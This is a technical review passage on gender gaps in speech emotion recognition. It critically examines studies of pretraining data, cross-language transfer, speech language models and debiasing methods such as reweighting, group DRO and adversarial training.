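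The two studies measured different things, which may matter more than either reason. Slaughter and colleagues tested whether women received higher predictions, while *Emo-bias* tested whether they received more accurate ones. If a system predicts "happy" more often for women, the extra correct predictions and extra false alarms partly cancel out in F1. An association could therefore shift the predictions, as Slaughter and colleagues found, without producing a consistent gap in F1.

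### Pretraining on women or on men

If gender patterns in the pretraining speech caused the gap, changing that speech should change the gap. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) made 100-hour audiobook training sets in seven gender mixes, from all women to all men. They pretrained two models, TERA and APC, on each mix, then trained linear classifiers for five tasks and scored women and men separately where they could.

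In speaker recognition, accuracy for women fell quickly as the share of men's speech rose, though a 10 to 20% share of women's speech was enough to close the gap. Emotion recognition, in contrast, was "comparatively agnostic to gender bias".

This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because Meng and colleagues changed the pretraining speech and kept everything after it the same. But the experiment is old and small. Both models had only three layers, and the emotion test used IEMOCAP, which has ten actors. The experiment varied how many women the models learned from but not how those women sounded, so it does not test whether pleasant-sounding women in the training speech create the association.

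### Where in the network a gap arises

Two studies from 2026 trace unfairness through the layers of pretrained models, but neither tests emotion recognition. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, trained linear probes on every layer for speaker identification and speech recognition. Some groups had higher error rates from the first layer. Fine-tuning the models for speech recognition lowered the errors but hardly changed the differences between groups, even when the training included a method meant to improve fairness.

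The gender gap depended on the task. Probes identified women less reliably than men at most layers, but in speech recognition the gap was negligible at every layer. Neither result shows whether the same embeddings would produce a gender gap in emotion recognition.

In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways embeddings can be worse for one group. The group's embeddings may be more scattered, so that the categories overlap, or they may be in a different place from other groups' embeddings. In their task, recognising individual speech sounds, scatter seemed to be the larger problem for disadvantaged groups, and gender gaps were below 1%.

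The distinction would matter for emotion too. If women's neutral clips were in a different place from men's, a classifier could learn that place from more clips of women, but more clips would help much less if the women's were just more scattered.

### A theorem about mixed-up information

Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that mixing information about the voice with information a task needs can force a difference between groups. Their proof concerns linear probes for the meaning of a text, not its emotion.

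They assume that an embedding is a sum of separate parts for text, voice and speaking style, plus noise. Each part occupies its own set of m directions, called a subspace. The groups, such as women and men, differ only in the voice part, and both speak the same texts in the same styles. The leakage Λ measures how much the text and voice subspaces overlap. It is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The result is:

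D² ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

D² is the average squared difference between the probe's mean outputs for the two groups, δ is the distance between the groups' mean embeddings, and ρ² is the share of the probe that lies in the text subspace.

The proof averages over random directions. If the difference between two groups points in a random direction within the voice subspace, then on average a share Λ of its squared length falls within the text subspace. A probe that reads one random direction out of the m in that subspace picks up 1/m of this share. The part of the probe outside the text subspace can only add to the average, so the formula gives a minimum.

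WavLM's leakage is 0.29, so with m = 8 and a probe entirely within the text subspace, the typical difference in output is √(0.29/8), or 19% of the distance between the groups. For Parakeet, a speech recogniser with a leakage of 0.56, the difference is 26%.

Shamsaie and Modarressi checked this on 28,800 synthetic clips, which combine 120 texts, 24 voices and ten speaking styles. Across ten speech models, leakage and the measured difference correlated at 0.93. This mostly confirms the mathematics, because they averaged over many directions, much as the theorem does. The theorem also limits only how equal the groups' average outputs can be, which resembles statistical parity, and doesn't imply that the probe makes more errors for one group.

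For emotion, the leakage between voice and text is a poor guide. The table shows the gender gap in how well four of the ten models' embeddings separate speaking styles such as cheerful, sad and angry.

| Model | Leakage between voice and text | Gender gap for speaking style |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 0.56 | 0.035 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.51 | 0.031 |
| WavLM Large | 0.29 | 0.036 |
| emotion2vec | 0.31 | 0.052 |

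Across all ten models, the correlation between the gap and this leakage is about −0.4, so the gap does not grow with the leakage. The largest gap is in emotion2vec, a model made for emotion. The overlap between voice and emotion would be a more relevant measure.

Shamsaie and Modarressi also trained an add-on for WavLM that separates text, voice and style. With it, the gender gap in recall on CREMA-D fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and the gap in CCC for valence on MSP-Podcast from 0.07 to 0.03. Part of this improvement may come from training on equal amounts of speech from each kind of voice. When they trained the add-on without that balance, leakage stayed low but much of the improvement in the accent gap disappeared. They do not report the same comparison for gender and emotion.

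### Why average error favours the larger group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all clips, so the gender with fewer clips has less influence on the result. This matters when no single rule suits both genders. Suppose a simple system detects excitement when the pitch exceeds a cut-off, that the best cut-off is 250 Hz for women and 150 Hz for men, and that the error grows with the square of the distance from the best value. If women supply 20% of the clips, the cut-off with the lowest average error is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 150 = 170 Hz. That is 80 Hz from the women's best value and 20 Hz from the men's, so the error is 16 times as large for women as for men. With equal numbers of clips, the cut-off would be 200 Hz and the error would be the same for both.

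A system that can detect gender can learn a separate cut-off for each group instead of compromising on one, so gender information in a pretrained model may reduce this kind of gap. But the smaller group still has fewer examples to learn its cut-off from, and a small classifier on top of an unchanged model may not be flexible enough to learn both cut-offs.

Minimising average error explains why a model does worse on the smaller group, but not why happiness is often easier to recognise in women even where men supply more of the clips. In *CO-VADA*, ordinary training left a gap in true positive rates between women and men for every emotion, from 0.24 for sadness to 0.38 for happiness. The objective was the same throughout, so the differences between emotions must come from the data or the voices. Changing the objective to penalise unequal errors would not correct biased labels.

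### An improvement that reversed the gap

An experiment on Urdu speech shows how much changing the training objective can shift the gender gap, even as the overall score improves. *Learning More with Less* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses emotion recognition in languages with few labelled recordings. Its baseline was Whisper's audio encoder, fine-tuned on English emotion data and tested on Urdu.

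Their first alternative inserted a stage before the emotion training. Using Common Voice recordings in German, Urdu and Bangla, the network learned to give similar embeddings to clips from the same speaker and different embeddings to clips from different speakers. For two clips i and j by one speaker, it minimised:

loss = −log [exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/τ)]

Here sim is cosine similarity, k runs over clips by other speakers, and τ controls how strongly the most similar clips count. The loss falls when i and j move closer together or when i moves away from the other speakers' clips.

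Gong and colleagues' second alternative, Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), uses no speaker labels. Two copies of a network receive differently distorted versions of the same clip, and one copy learns to match the other's output. The team combined BYOL with ordinary emotion training on English, reducing BYOL's weight from 80% at the start to 20% at the end.

On the Urdu test recordings, 86% of which came from men, the share of correct predictions was:

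| Training | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74% | 54% | +20 |
| Speaker-contrastive | 41% | 73% | −32 |
| BYOL | 55% | 66% | −11 |

The speaker-contrastive stage cost women 33 points and gained men 19. Because women supply only 14% of the clips, their loss lowers the overall accuracy by less than 5 points, while the men's gain raises it by about 16. (The overall accuracy that Gong and colleagues report rose by only 5 points, from 59.7% to 64.8%, so the figures by gender may come from a different set of runs.)

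Gong and colleagues suspect that the stage favoured men because it drew speakers at random from Urdu recordings that were mostly of men. This may be because the network could tell a woman in such a sample from nearly all the other speakers by gender alone, without learning much else about her voice, but would have to learn finer differences to tell the men apart.

They did not repeat the stage with equal numbers of women and men to test this. The better balance under BYOL does not confirm it either, because BYOL also learned from different recordings, including unlabelled clips from the Urdu emotion corpus. In the other corpora, the speaker-contrastive stage improved accuracy equally for both genders. The Urdu figures for women also rest on fewer than 70 clips, since each of the five test sets had under 100 clips.

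## What happens with a new corpus, a new language or a speech language model

A change in training reversed the gender gap on the Urdu recordings. A finished system's gender gap can also change on new recordings, even if the system treated women and men alike on the corpus its developers used.

### Why balance may not carry over

A hypothetical system detects 80% of the sad clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as sad, for both women and men. In the developers' corpus, 20% of each gender's clips are sad, so the system predicts sadness for 24% of the women's clips and 24% of the men's. It therefore has no gender gap under equalised odds or parity.

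In a new corpus, the women may talk about sadder things. If 40% of their clips are sad, the system predicts sadness for 38% of the women's clips and still for 24% of the men's. The parity gap is then 0.14, although the system recognises emotion exactly as well as before.

New raters can also create a difference in false positive rates between women and men. Suppose the emotion mix stays the same, but the new raters label as neutral a quarter of the women's clips that the old raters would have labelled sad. The system still predicts sadness for most of these clips, and each such prediction now counts as a false positive. The false positive rate rises to 14% for women and stays at 10% for men.

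Recording conditions and ways of expressing emotion also affect gender bias. Telephone codecs degrade women's voices more than men's, so a system trained on studio recordings could lose more accuracy for women than for men on telephone calls. If women who speak another language rarely get quieter when sad, a system that relies on quietness to detect sadness will miss more of their sadness.

MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast are similar in many of these conditions because their makers followed the same procedure. But the language, speakers and raters differ, and so do the gender gaps. Lin and colleagues found a consistent link between women's speech and positive emotion only in the systems trained on Mandarin.

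### From English podcasts to Mandarin ones

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee tested whether fairness carries over between these two corpora. They trained systems on MSP-Podcast, adapted them to BIIC-Podcast in several ways and tested them on both. They used 49,018 English clips and about 18,700 Mandarin ones, split almost evenly between women and men. Each system had one yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a clip is angry.

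Their score is unweighted average recall. For anger, this is the average of the share of angry clips that the system recognises as angry and the share of other clips that it recognises as not angry. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

Phonetic anchoring, one of the methods, connects the two languages through a shared representation of speech sounds. With it, average recall for anger in Mandarin was 58.01% for men and 71.79% for women. In English, the same system's scores for women and men differed by less than 3 points. The table gives the average size of the gender gap over anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, regardless of which gender scored higher.

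| Method | Gap in English (points) | Gap in Mandarin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot adaptation | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| Phonetic anchoring | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Phonetic anchoring with Fairway | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Phonetic anchoring with reweighting | 2.5 | 9.4 |

All five systems had larger gaps in Mandarin. Upadhyay and colleagues applied the debiasing methods Fairway and reweighting only to the English side. Reweighting narrowed the gap in English by about a point but made no difference in Mandarin.

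The results for the parity gap are more mixed. For anger, it fell after reweighting from 0.380 to 0.159 in English and from 0.534 to 0.321 in Mandarin, a drop of a little over 0.2 in each language. Upadhyay and colleagues take the larger remaining gap in Mandarin as a sign that fairness did not carry over. The equalised odds gap supports their conclusion better. For anger, it fell from 0.384 to 0.168 in English, but only from 0.459 to 0.416 in Mandarin.

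None of these figures is precise. The paper reports the reweighted system in two tables, and the gaps in Mandarin (women minus men, in points) disagree:

| Emotion | One table | The other table |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −8.2 | +9.4 |
| Happiness | +10.5 | +5.3 |
| Anger | +8.5 | −7.6 |
| Sadness | +10.4 | −8.8 |

For three of the four emotions, the gender that is ahead differs between the two tables, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the tables come from separate sets of runs, a gap of 8 to 10 points can change sign between sets, even though Upadhyay and colleagues averaged ten repetitions. The direction of any single gap in this study is therefore weak evidence, including the 14-point gap for anger. The increase from English to Mandarin is more reliable because it appears in both tables.

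### Training for fairness on both corpora

Upadhyay and colleagues propose combined fairness adaptation, which trains for fairness on both corpora at once. They train a second network to predict the speaker's gender from the emotion system's internal representation, and train the emotion system to make those predictions fail. Another term in the training objective moves clips from the same gender closer together and clips from different genders further apart, to align the women in one corpus with the women in the other, and likewise the men. But separating women from men also makes gender easier to predict, so the two parts of the objective partly conflict.

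On the Mandarin clips, this worked better than reweighting. The average gap in recall fell from 7.8 to 2.7 points, and the parity gap for anger fell from 0.363 to 0.260. The term that aligns the genders lowered the parity gap for all four emotions, but it did not help with the recall gap, which averaged 2.5 points without it.

Overall average recall was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than with phonetic anchoring alone, but the overall scores are hard to reconcile with the scores for each gender. For anger, phonetic anchoring scored 76.46% overall, which is higher than its score for either men or women. This can happen only if anger is much more common in one gender's test clips and the system's predictions follow that difference. The other three emotions show the same pattern, so the overall scores may come from different runs, and the true size of the drop is uncertain.

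It is also unclear how much gender information the adaptation removed. For anger, a gender detector applied to the adapted system was right 36% of the time in English and 35% in Mandarin, whereas guessing would give about 50%. Reversing the detector's answers would make it right 64% and 65% of the time, so it still has information about gender.

Even within a single corpus, a system can fail to generalise to new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Asamoah Owusu, in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that published systems with over 90% accuracy may have learned to recognise speakers instead of emotions. They retrain such systems on RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE, once with clips split at random and once with separate speakers held out for testing. A gender gap measured on a random split may also not hold for new speakers.

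### How a speech language model answers

A speech language model joins a speech encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the recording into embeddings, and the language model receives these and a written prompt, such as a request to choose one of seven emotions. It writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token. This is zero-shot use if the model has had no training on the task and the prompt contains no examples.

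To get a rating on a scale, Licht uses these probabilities directly:

rating = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over every point s on the scale

For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.1 to "2", 0.6 to "3" and 0.3 to "4", the rating is 3.2.

Speech language models can use the words as well as the voice. *Audio System One Model* (2026) finds that they mostly rely on the words when the words carry emotion. A gender gap that comes from the voice could therefore shrink when the words make the emotion obvious. But a language model may also have learned stereotypes about women's and men's emotions from text, which could create another gap.

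Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *VoxEmo* (2026) tested five prompts with two models on 35 datasets. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points of macro-F1 on 11 datasets, and by 49 points on one of them. A gender gap measured with one prompt may therefore change with another.

### One sitcom in three languages

Pang, Gao and colleagues compared gender gaps in five speech language models in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*. They tested the models on dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* in English, Japanese and German. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

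*MELD-ST* (Chen, Yahata and colleagues, 2024) takes its emotion labels from an earlier English corpus, *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), for which three annotators watched each clip and chose one of seven emotions. *MELD-ST* added the Japanese and German dubbing from a Blu-ray disc and kept the English labels. No one rated the dubbed voices, so if a Japanese actor delivers an angry line calmly, a model that detects no anger is marked wrong. The English labels are not fully reliable either, since agreement among the annotators was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.43) and *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026) reports wrong labels on several clips.

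A few voices also dominate the material. Poria and colleagues count 100 speakers in the MELD test set, but the series revolves around six friends, three women and three men, who appear in all ten seasons (*Interaction dynamics in 'Friends'*, 2026). All the other characters together do speak more often than any one of the six, according to *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025), which covers the whole series. Even so, the results for women probably depend mostly on Rachel, Monica and Phoebe, and on the actresses who dubbed them.

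Pang and colleagues measured the gaps in accuracy, weighted F1, true positive rate and false positive rate, then averaged the four. The average has no sign, so it does not show which gender a model favours. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the average gap with speech alone, and the figure after it is the average gap with speech and a transcript.

| Model | Weighted F1, speech alone | Gap in English | Gap in Japanese | Gap in German |
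|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini audio | 45.9 | 6.0 → 4.2 | 2.6 → 4.3 | 3.7 → 6.0 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 44.8 | 7.0 → 3.9 | 3.2 → 3.0 | 5.1 → 2.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 5.8 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 2.9 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 3.5 → 5.6 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 6.4 → 4.2 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.4 | 2.2 → 6.9 | 1.9 → 4.1 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

(The paper gives 4.8 for Kimi-Audio in English with a transcript, but its four gaps average 4.1.)

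No language has the smallest gap for every model. The transcript narrowed the gap in nine of the fifteen cases and widened it in six. It narrowed the gap in all three languages for Voxtral-Mini and Kimi-Audio, and widened it in all three for Ultravox.

Ultravox has the smallest gaps on speech alone, but it is also the weakest model, and weak models often have small gaps. About 47% of the lines are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would give about 47% accuracy. With speech alone, none of the five models reached that accuracy over the three languages together, and Ultravox was right only 25% of the time. When adding the transcript improved Ultravox's F1, its gaps grew.

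Chance probably accounts for a large part of the other gaps. The Japanese test set of Chen and colleagues has only about 25 fearful lines and 39 disgusted ones. If a perfectly fair model recognised 30% of the lines for each emotion, and half the lines came from women, chance alone would produce an average gap in true positive rates of about 8 points. For the four stronger models, the gaps in single languages ranged from 5.5 to 12.5 points.

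### Penalising the largest gap

Pang and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio on this material with a penalty for unequal errors. For each language, they calculate the difference between the average training loss on women's clips and on men's. They then penalise the largest of these differences:

total loss = average loss + λ × (largest gap)²

If the gaps are 0.20 in English, 0.10 in Japanese and 0.05 in German, only the English gap counts, and the penalty is 0.04λ. The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns the task. After each check on separate validation clips, λ changes by half the difference between the gap on those clips and 0.02, so a gap of 0.12 would raise λ by 0.05.

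The largest gap within a training step is a noisy measure. Each step uses 64 clips, about 11 for each gender in each language, so a few difficult clips can determine which language the method penalises.

With speech alone, the results over all three languages were:

| Training | Weighted F1 | TPR gap | FPR gap | F1 gap | Accuracy gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
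| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 51.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty improved recognition and reduced the average gap. The gap in true positive rates shrank, but the other three grew. With transcripts, the average gap was 3.4 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5 with the penalty.

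The method is designed to protect the language with the largest gap, but it left a 9.2-point accuracy gap on German speech, larger than any other model's gap in any language. This can happen because the penalty applies to the training loss rather than to accuracy, and the loss also depends on how confident the model is.

A fixed weight of 10 reduced the average gap on speech to 2.5 points, but it lowered F1 to 29.7, which is lower than without fine-tuning. As with Ultravox, the small gap mostly reflects poor recognition.

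### Do the models rate women as more agitated?

Licht measured the direction of the errors using five models released in 2025. The models received videos with sound, so they could use faces as well as voices. The videos showed either RAVDESS actors or speakers in the Canadian House of Commons. Licht gave each model three rated examples and asked it to rate arousal, then subtracted the average human rating from the model's.

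The table shows the average error for women minus the average error for men, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive number means the model gave women higher arousal scores, relative to men, than human raters did.

| Model | RAVDESS | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.066 | +0.031 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | +0.049 | −0.039 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | +0.080 | +0.024 |
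| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | +0.002 | +0.028 |

On RAVDESS, all five models underrated both women and men on average, but underrated men more. The human raters had already scored the women in these videos about 0.055 higher than the men, so the gap between women and men would grow to about 0.12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Licht reports nine of the ten differences as highly significant, but the test overstates the evidence because it treats 120 resampled averages for women and 120 for men as new observations. Drawing more resamples would make any difference look more significant. Recalculating from the published effect sizes puts the three largest differences on RAVDESS about four to six standard errors from zero, the one for Gemini 3 Flash Preview less than one, and those for parliament between 1.5 and 2.3.

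Even these figures may be too favourable, because they seem to have been calculated as if several videos of one speaker were independent. The evidence for a bias is therefore fairly good for three models on acted speech and weak for parliamentary speech. The models' ratings of parliamentary speech were also poor in general, correlating with human ratings at 0.46 at most.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two newer models in 2026, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. They gave each model 11,520 of their synthetic clips, covering four of the ten speaking styles. The OpenAI model recognised the style in 71.4% of the clips with female voices and 65.2% of those with male voices. For the Google model, the figures were 73.0% and 67.9%.

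Every voice spoke every text in every style, so differences in wording or in the mix of styles cannot explain these gaps. A gap in recognising style also does not have to come with a gap in recognising words. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of earlier audio models, found no significant difference between female and male speakers in most of its speech recognition comparisons.

However, a single speech synthesiser produced all the clips. If it makes a cheerful or sad style clearer in female voices, any model would recognise the style more often in them. Similar gaps in models from two companies do not rule this out, because both models received the same recordings. People checked 8% of the clips, with good agreement on style (kappa 0.76), but that figure combines female and male voices.

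## What debiasing experiments reveal about the sources

A debiasing experiment deliberately changes one suspected source of a gender gap. If researchers remove that source and the gap closes, the source probably contributed to it. Comparisons between corpora, languages or models can also suggest where a gap comes from, but too much else usually differs between them to identify the cause.

A remedy can close a gap without removing its source. Suppose a system recognises 80% of the sad clips from men but only 50% of those from women, because its features blur higher voices. A developer could lower the cut-off for women until the system finds 80% of their sad clips too. This would close the gap in true positive rates (TPR), but the features would be as poor as before, and the system would label more of the women's neutral clips as sad. A remedy can also close a gap by making the system worse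 for the gender it recognised better. If a remedy fails, the suspected source may still be real, because the remedy may not have removed it.

*EMO-Debias*, the largest set of such experiments, compares 13 remedies. Lin and colleagues applied them to training sets they had skewed to a gender ratio of about 1:20 within each emotion, so they mainly tested whether each remedy could correct for an imbalance they had created. The table shows some of the results with WavLM. The balanced-data row shows the results of ordinary training on a set with equal numbers of women's and men's clips for each emotion.

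| Training | Macro-F1, MSP-Podcast | TPR gap | F1 gap | Parity gap | Macro-F1, CREMA-D | TPR gap | F1 gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1:20 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, balanced data | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
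| Worst group | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Worst group, adjusted for size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gap penalty | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Adversary | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Learning from failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Low variance | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

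### Balancing the training clips

Reweighting makes each clip from the rarer gender count for more during training. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, give the formula:

total loss = Σ (n_c / n_cg) × L_cg, summed over every emotion c and gender g

Here L_cg is the loss on clips with emotion c from gender g, n_cg is the number of those clips, and n_c is the number of clips with emotion c from both genders. Their results on CREMA-D match those in *EMO-Debias* to two decimals, so the two studies probably used the same method and even the same runs.

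The skewed MSP-Podcast set has 2,051 sad clips from women and 102 from men. Reweighting gives each of the women's sad clips a weight of 2,153/2,051, or 1.05, and each of the men's a weight of 2,153/102, or 21.1. Both genders then carry the same total weight for sadness, and the same holds for every other emotion. This corrects both the overall gender imbalance and the difference in emotion mix, so a male voice is no longer evidence against sadness. But the model still has only 102 sad clips from men to learn from.

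Downsampling instead discards clips for each emotion from the gender with more until both have the same number. On MSP-Podcast, this leaves 1,377 clips from each gender, or 9% of the training set.

On MSP-Podcast, reweighting reduced the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.08, the same gap as on balanced data. Reweighting adds no new examples, so the extra gap caused by the skew must come mostly from the unequal weights, and little of it from a lack of varied examples.

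Reweighting also lowered macro-F1 on MSP-Podcast from 0.43 to 0.37. Lin and colleagues call its macro-F1 comparable to that of ordinary training, which is true on CREMA-D, but the loss on MSP-Podcast is 14%. With XLSR, the other pretrained model they tested, macro-F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.36. Weak systems often have small gaps, but training on the balanced set gave the same TPR gap as reweighting with a macro-F1 of 0.41. This makes it less likely that reweighting closed the gap merely by making recognition worse.

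Reweighting worked less well on CREMA-D, where it left a TPR gap of 0.17, compared with 0.10 on balanced data. One of the skewed CREMA-D training sets has 58 sad clips from women and two from men. Reweighting makes each of the men's clips count 30 times, but the model still trains on only two different examples of sad men. Downsampling, which keeps two sad clips from each gender, left a gap of 0.09. So the number of different examples does seem to matter once one gender has only a handful.

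Random guesses cannot favour either gender, but when Lin and colleagues scored them on CREMA-D, they still had a TPR gap of 0.060, with a macro-F1 of 0.360. That gap comes entirely from chance in small test groups, so downsampling's gap of 0.09 is not far above what a perfectly fair system might show.

These results concern an imbalance far larger than those in real corpora. When the numbers of women's and men's clips are more balanced, reweighting has less to correct, so it should narrow the gap less.

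### Training for the worse-off gender

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the larger one:

loss = max(average loss on women's clips, average loss on men's clips)

If the data has fewer clips of women than of men and the model fits women's speech less well, women's average loss is higher and training focuses on their clips. This corrects for the difference in the number of clips but not for differences in the emotions they express. A model that detects sadness in women but misses it in men can still have the same average loss for both if it does better on men for another emotion, such as neutral speech.

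On MSP-Podcast, group DRO left the TPR gap at 0.19, while reweighting cut it to 0.08. This is some evidence that the emotion mix in the training data contributed more to the gap than the number of women and men did. The skewed training sets alone could not show which mattered more. The evidence is indirect because the two methods also train differently. Group DRO doesn't give women and men equal weight at every step, and on CREMA-D it did almost as well as reweighting.

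A variant adds a term for the size of each group:

loss = max over both genders of (average loss + λ/√n)

where n is the number of clips from that gender. With λ = 20, the value used for MSP-Podcast, the term is 0.30 for the 4,364 clips from women and 0.13 for the 24,659 from men. Training therefore concentrates on women until their average loss is about 0.18 below the men's. The term is meant to keep the model from memorising the smaller group's clips and then doing poorly on new ones. The TPR gap fell a little further, to 0.16.

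Lin and colleagues list this variant among the most robust methods because it lowers the gaps with little loss of macro-F1, but its share of correct yes-or-no decisions fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on MSP-Podcast. They also report that eight methods reduced every kind of gap on both corpora with WavLM, but only reweighting and downsampling did so when the results are taken to two decimal places.

### Penalising unequal recall

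Instead of changing the weights of clips, developers can add the gap itself to the training objective. Gorrostieta and colleagues tried this in 2019, penalising differences in recall for low and for high activation:

loss = −CCC + α × (|recall gap for low activation| + |recall gap for high activation|)

The researchers also trained an adversary, a small second model for predicting the speaker's gender. They trained each version with ten random seeds, used validation data to pick one model, and tested only that model. Negative gaps mean lower scores for women.

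| Training | CCC | CCC gap | Sum of recall gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |
| Adversary | 0.518 | +0.072 | +0.038 |

The penalty reduced the CCC gap by about a quarter and lowered overall CCC by 0.023. Gorrostieta and colleagues do not give separate scores for women and men, but treating overall CCC as an average in which women supply 67% of the clips gives a rough estimate. With the penalty, the estimated CCC for women stayed at about 0.60, while that for men fell from 0.84 to 0.78. With the adversary, it fell to about 0.54 for women and 0.47 for men. These figures are approximate because CCCs don't average exactly this way, but the gap seems to have shrunk because the system got worse for men, not because it got better for women.

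Neither remedy tests the causes that Gorrostieta and colleagues suspected. The penalty pushes the model toward more equal results, but it adds no women to the training set, doesn't change the acoustic features, and leaves whatever caused the inequality in place. Most of the CCC gap also remained, perhaps because recall doesn't measure the size of errors within each half of the scale.

The gap penalty in *EMO-Debias* works in a similar way:

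loss = emotion loss + 4 × (TPR gap + FPR gap)

The penalty lowered the TPR gap only from 0.19 to 0.17 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.28 to 0.27 on CREMA-D. The batch size may be one reason the reductions were so small. Training used batches of 32 clips, and only 102 of the 29,023 clips were of sad men, so about one batch in nine contains a sad man. If the penalty is calculated within each batch, most batches provide no information about how well the model recognises sadness in men. A fixed penalty of this general kind, tested in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, also narrowed the gap, but recognition became much worse as the penalty's weight increased.

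### Removing gender information

If systems use gender as a clue to emotion, a system that cannot detect gender should have a smaller gap. Adversarial training tries to build one, with this objective:

loss = emotion loss − λ × gender loss

Adversarial debiasing subtracts the adversary's loss from the emotion system's loss, which rewards the emotion system when the adversary predicts the speaker's gender badly. In *EMO-Debias*, this cut the parity gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.12 to 0.03, but it raised the true positive rate (TPR) gap from 0.19 to 0.52 and the F1 gap from 0.13 to 0.48. Using three adversaries instead of one gave nearly the same result, as did using XLSR.

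An identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision, such as sad or not sad, helps to interpret this:

parity gap = p_w × TPR gap + (1 − p_w) × FPR gap + (p_w − p_m) × (TPR_m − FPR_m)

Here p_w and p_m are the shares of women's and men's clips labelled sad, and TPR_m and FPR_m are the men's true and false positive rates. In the MSP-Podcast test set, the two shares are almost equal for most emotions, so the last term is close to zero. If the parity gap is also close to zero, the gender with the higher true positive rate must have the lower false positive rate.

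By contrast, a system that uses gender as a clue predicts sadness more often for women, for example, which raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates for them. The adversary may therefore have removed the clue, as intended, but left a system that recognises emotion far better in one gender than in the other.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. On CREMA-D, macro-F1 fell only from 0.65 to 0.64, while the F1 gap between genders grew from 0.12 to 0.66. The overall F1 for an emotion always lies between the women's and the men's. If both genders carried equal weight, one would have to score about 0.97 and the other 0.31. On the same assumption, the scores under ordinary training are about 0.71 and 0.59. Removing gender information would therefore have made recognition of one gender almost perfect. An error in the evaluation seems at least as likely as a real effect of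 this size.

Lin and colleagues also leave unclear what the adversary changed. They describe the pretrained model as frozen, but say that adversarial training updates it to confuse the gender classifier. They don't report how well a newly trained classifier could detect gender afterwards. They suggest that emotions often occur together and that removing gender information disrupts the relations between them. That could explain why recognition got worse overall, but not why it got so much worse for one gender than the other.

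### Why removal can also remove emotion

Women supply 95% of the sad clips in the skewed training set, so any sign of sadness is also a sign that the speaker is a woman. An adversary that penalises every such sign also pushes the system to lose information about sadness.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how much this must cost at a minimum. If a system predicts an emotion equally often for both genders, then

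error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |p_w − p_m|

If a system labels the same share q of each gender's clips as sad, and the true shares are p_w for women and p_m for men, it must be wrong on at least |q − p_w| of the women's clips and |q − p_m| of the men's. These two minimums add up to at least |p_w − p_m|. In the skewed training set, 47.0% of the women's clips and 0.4% of the men's are sad, so a system with perfect parity would have an error rate of at least 23% for one of the genders on sadness alone.

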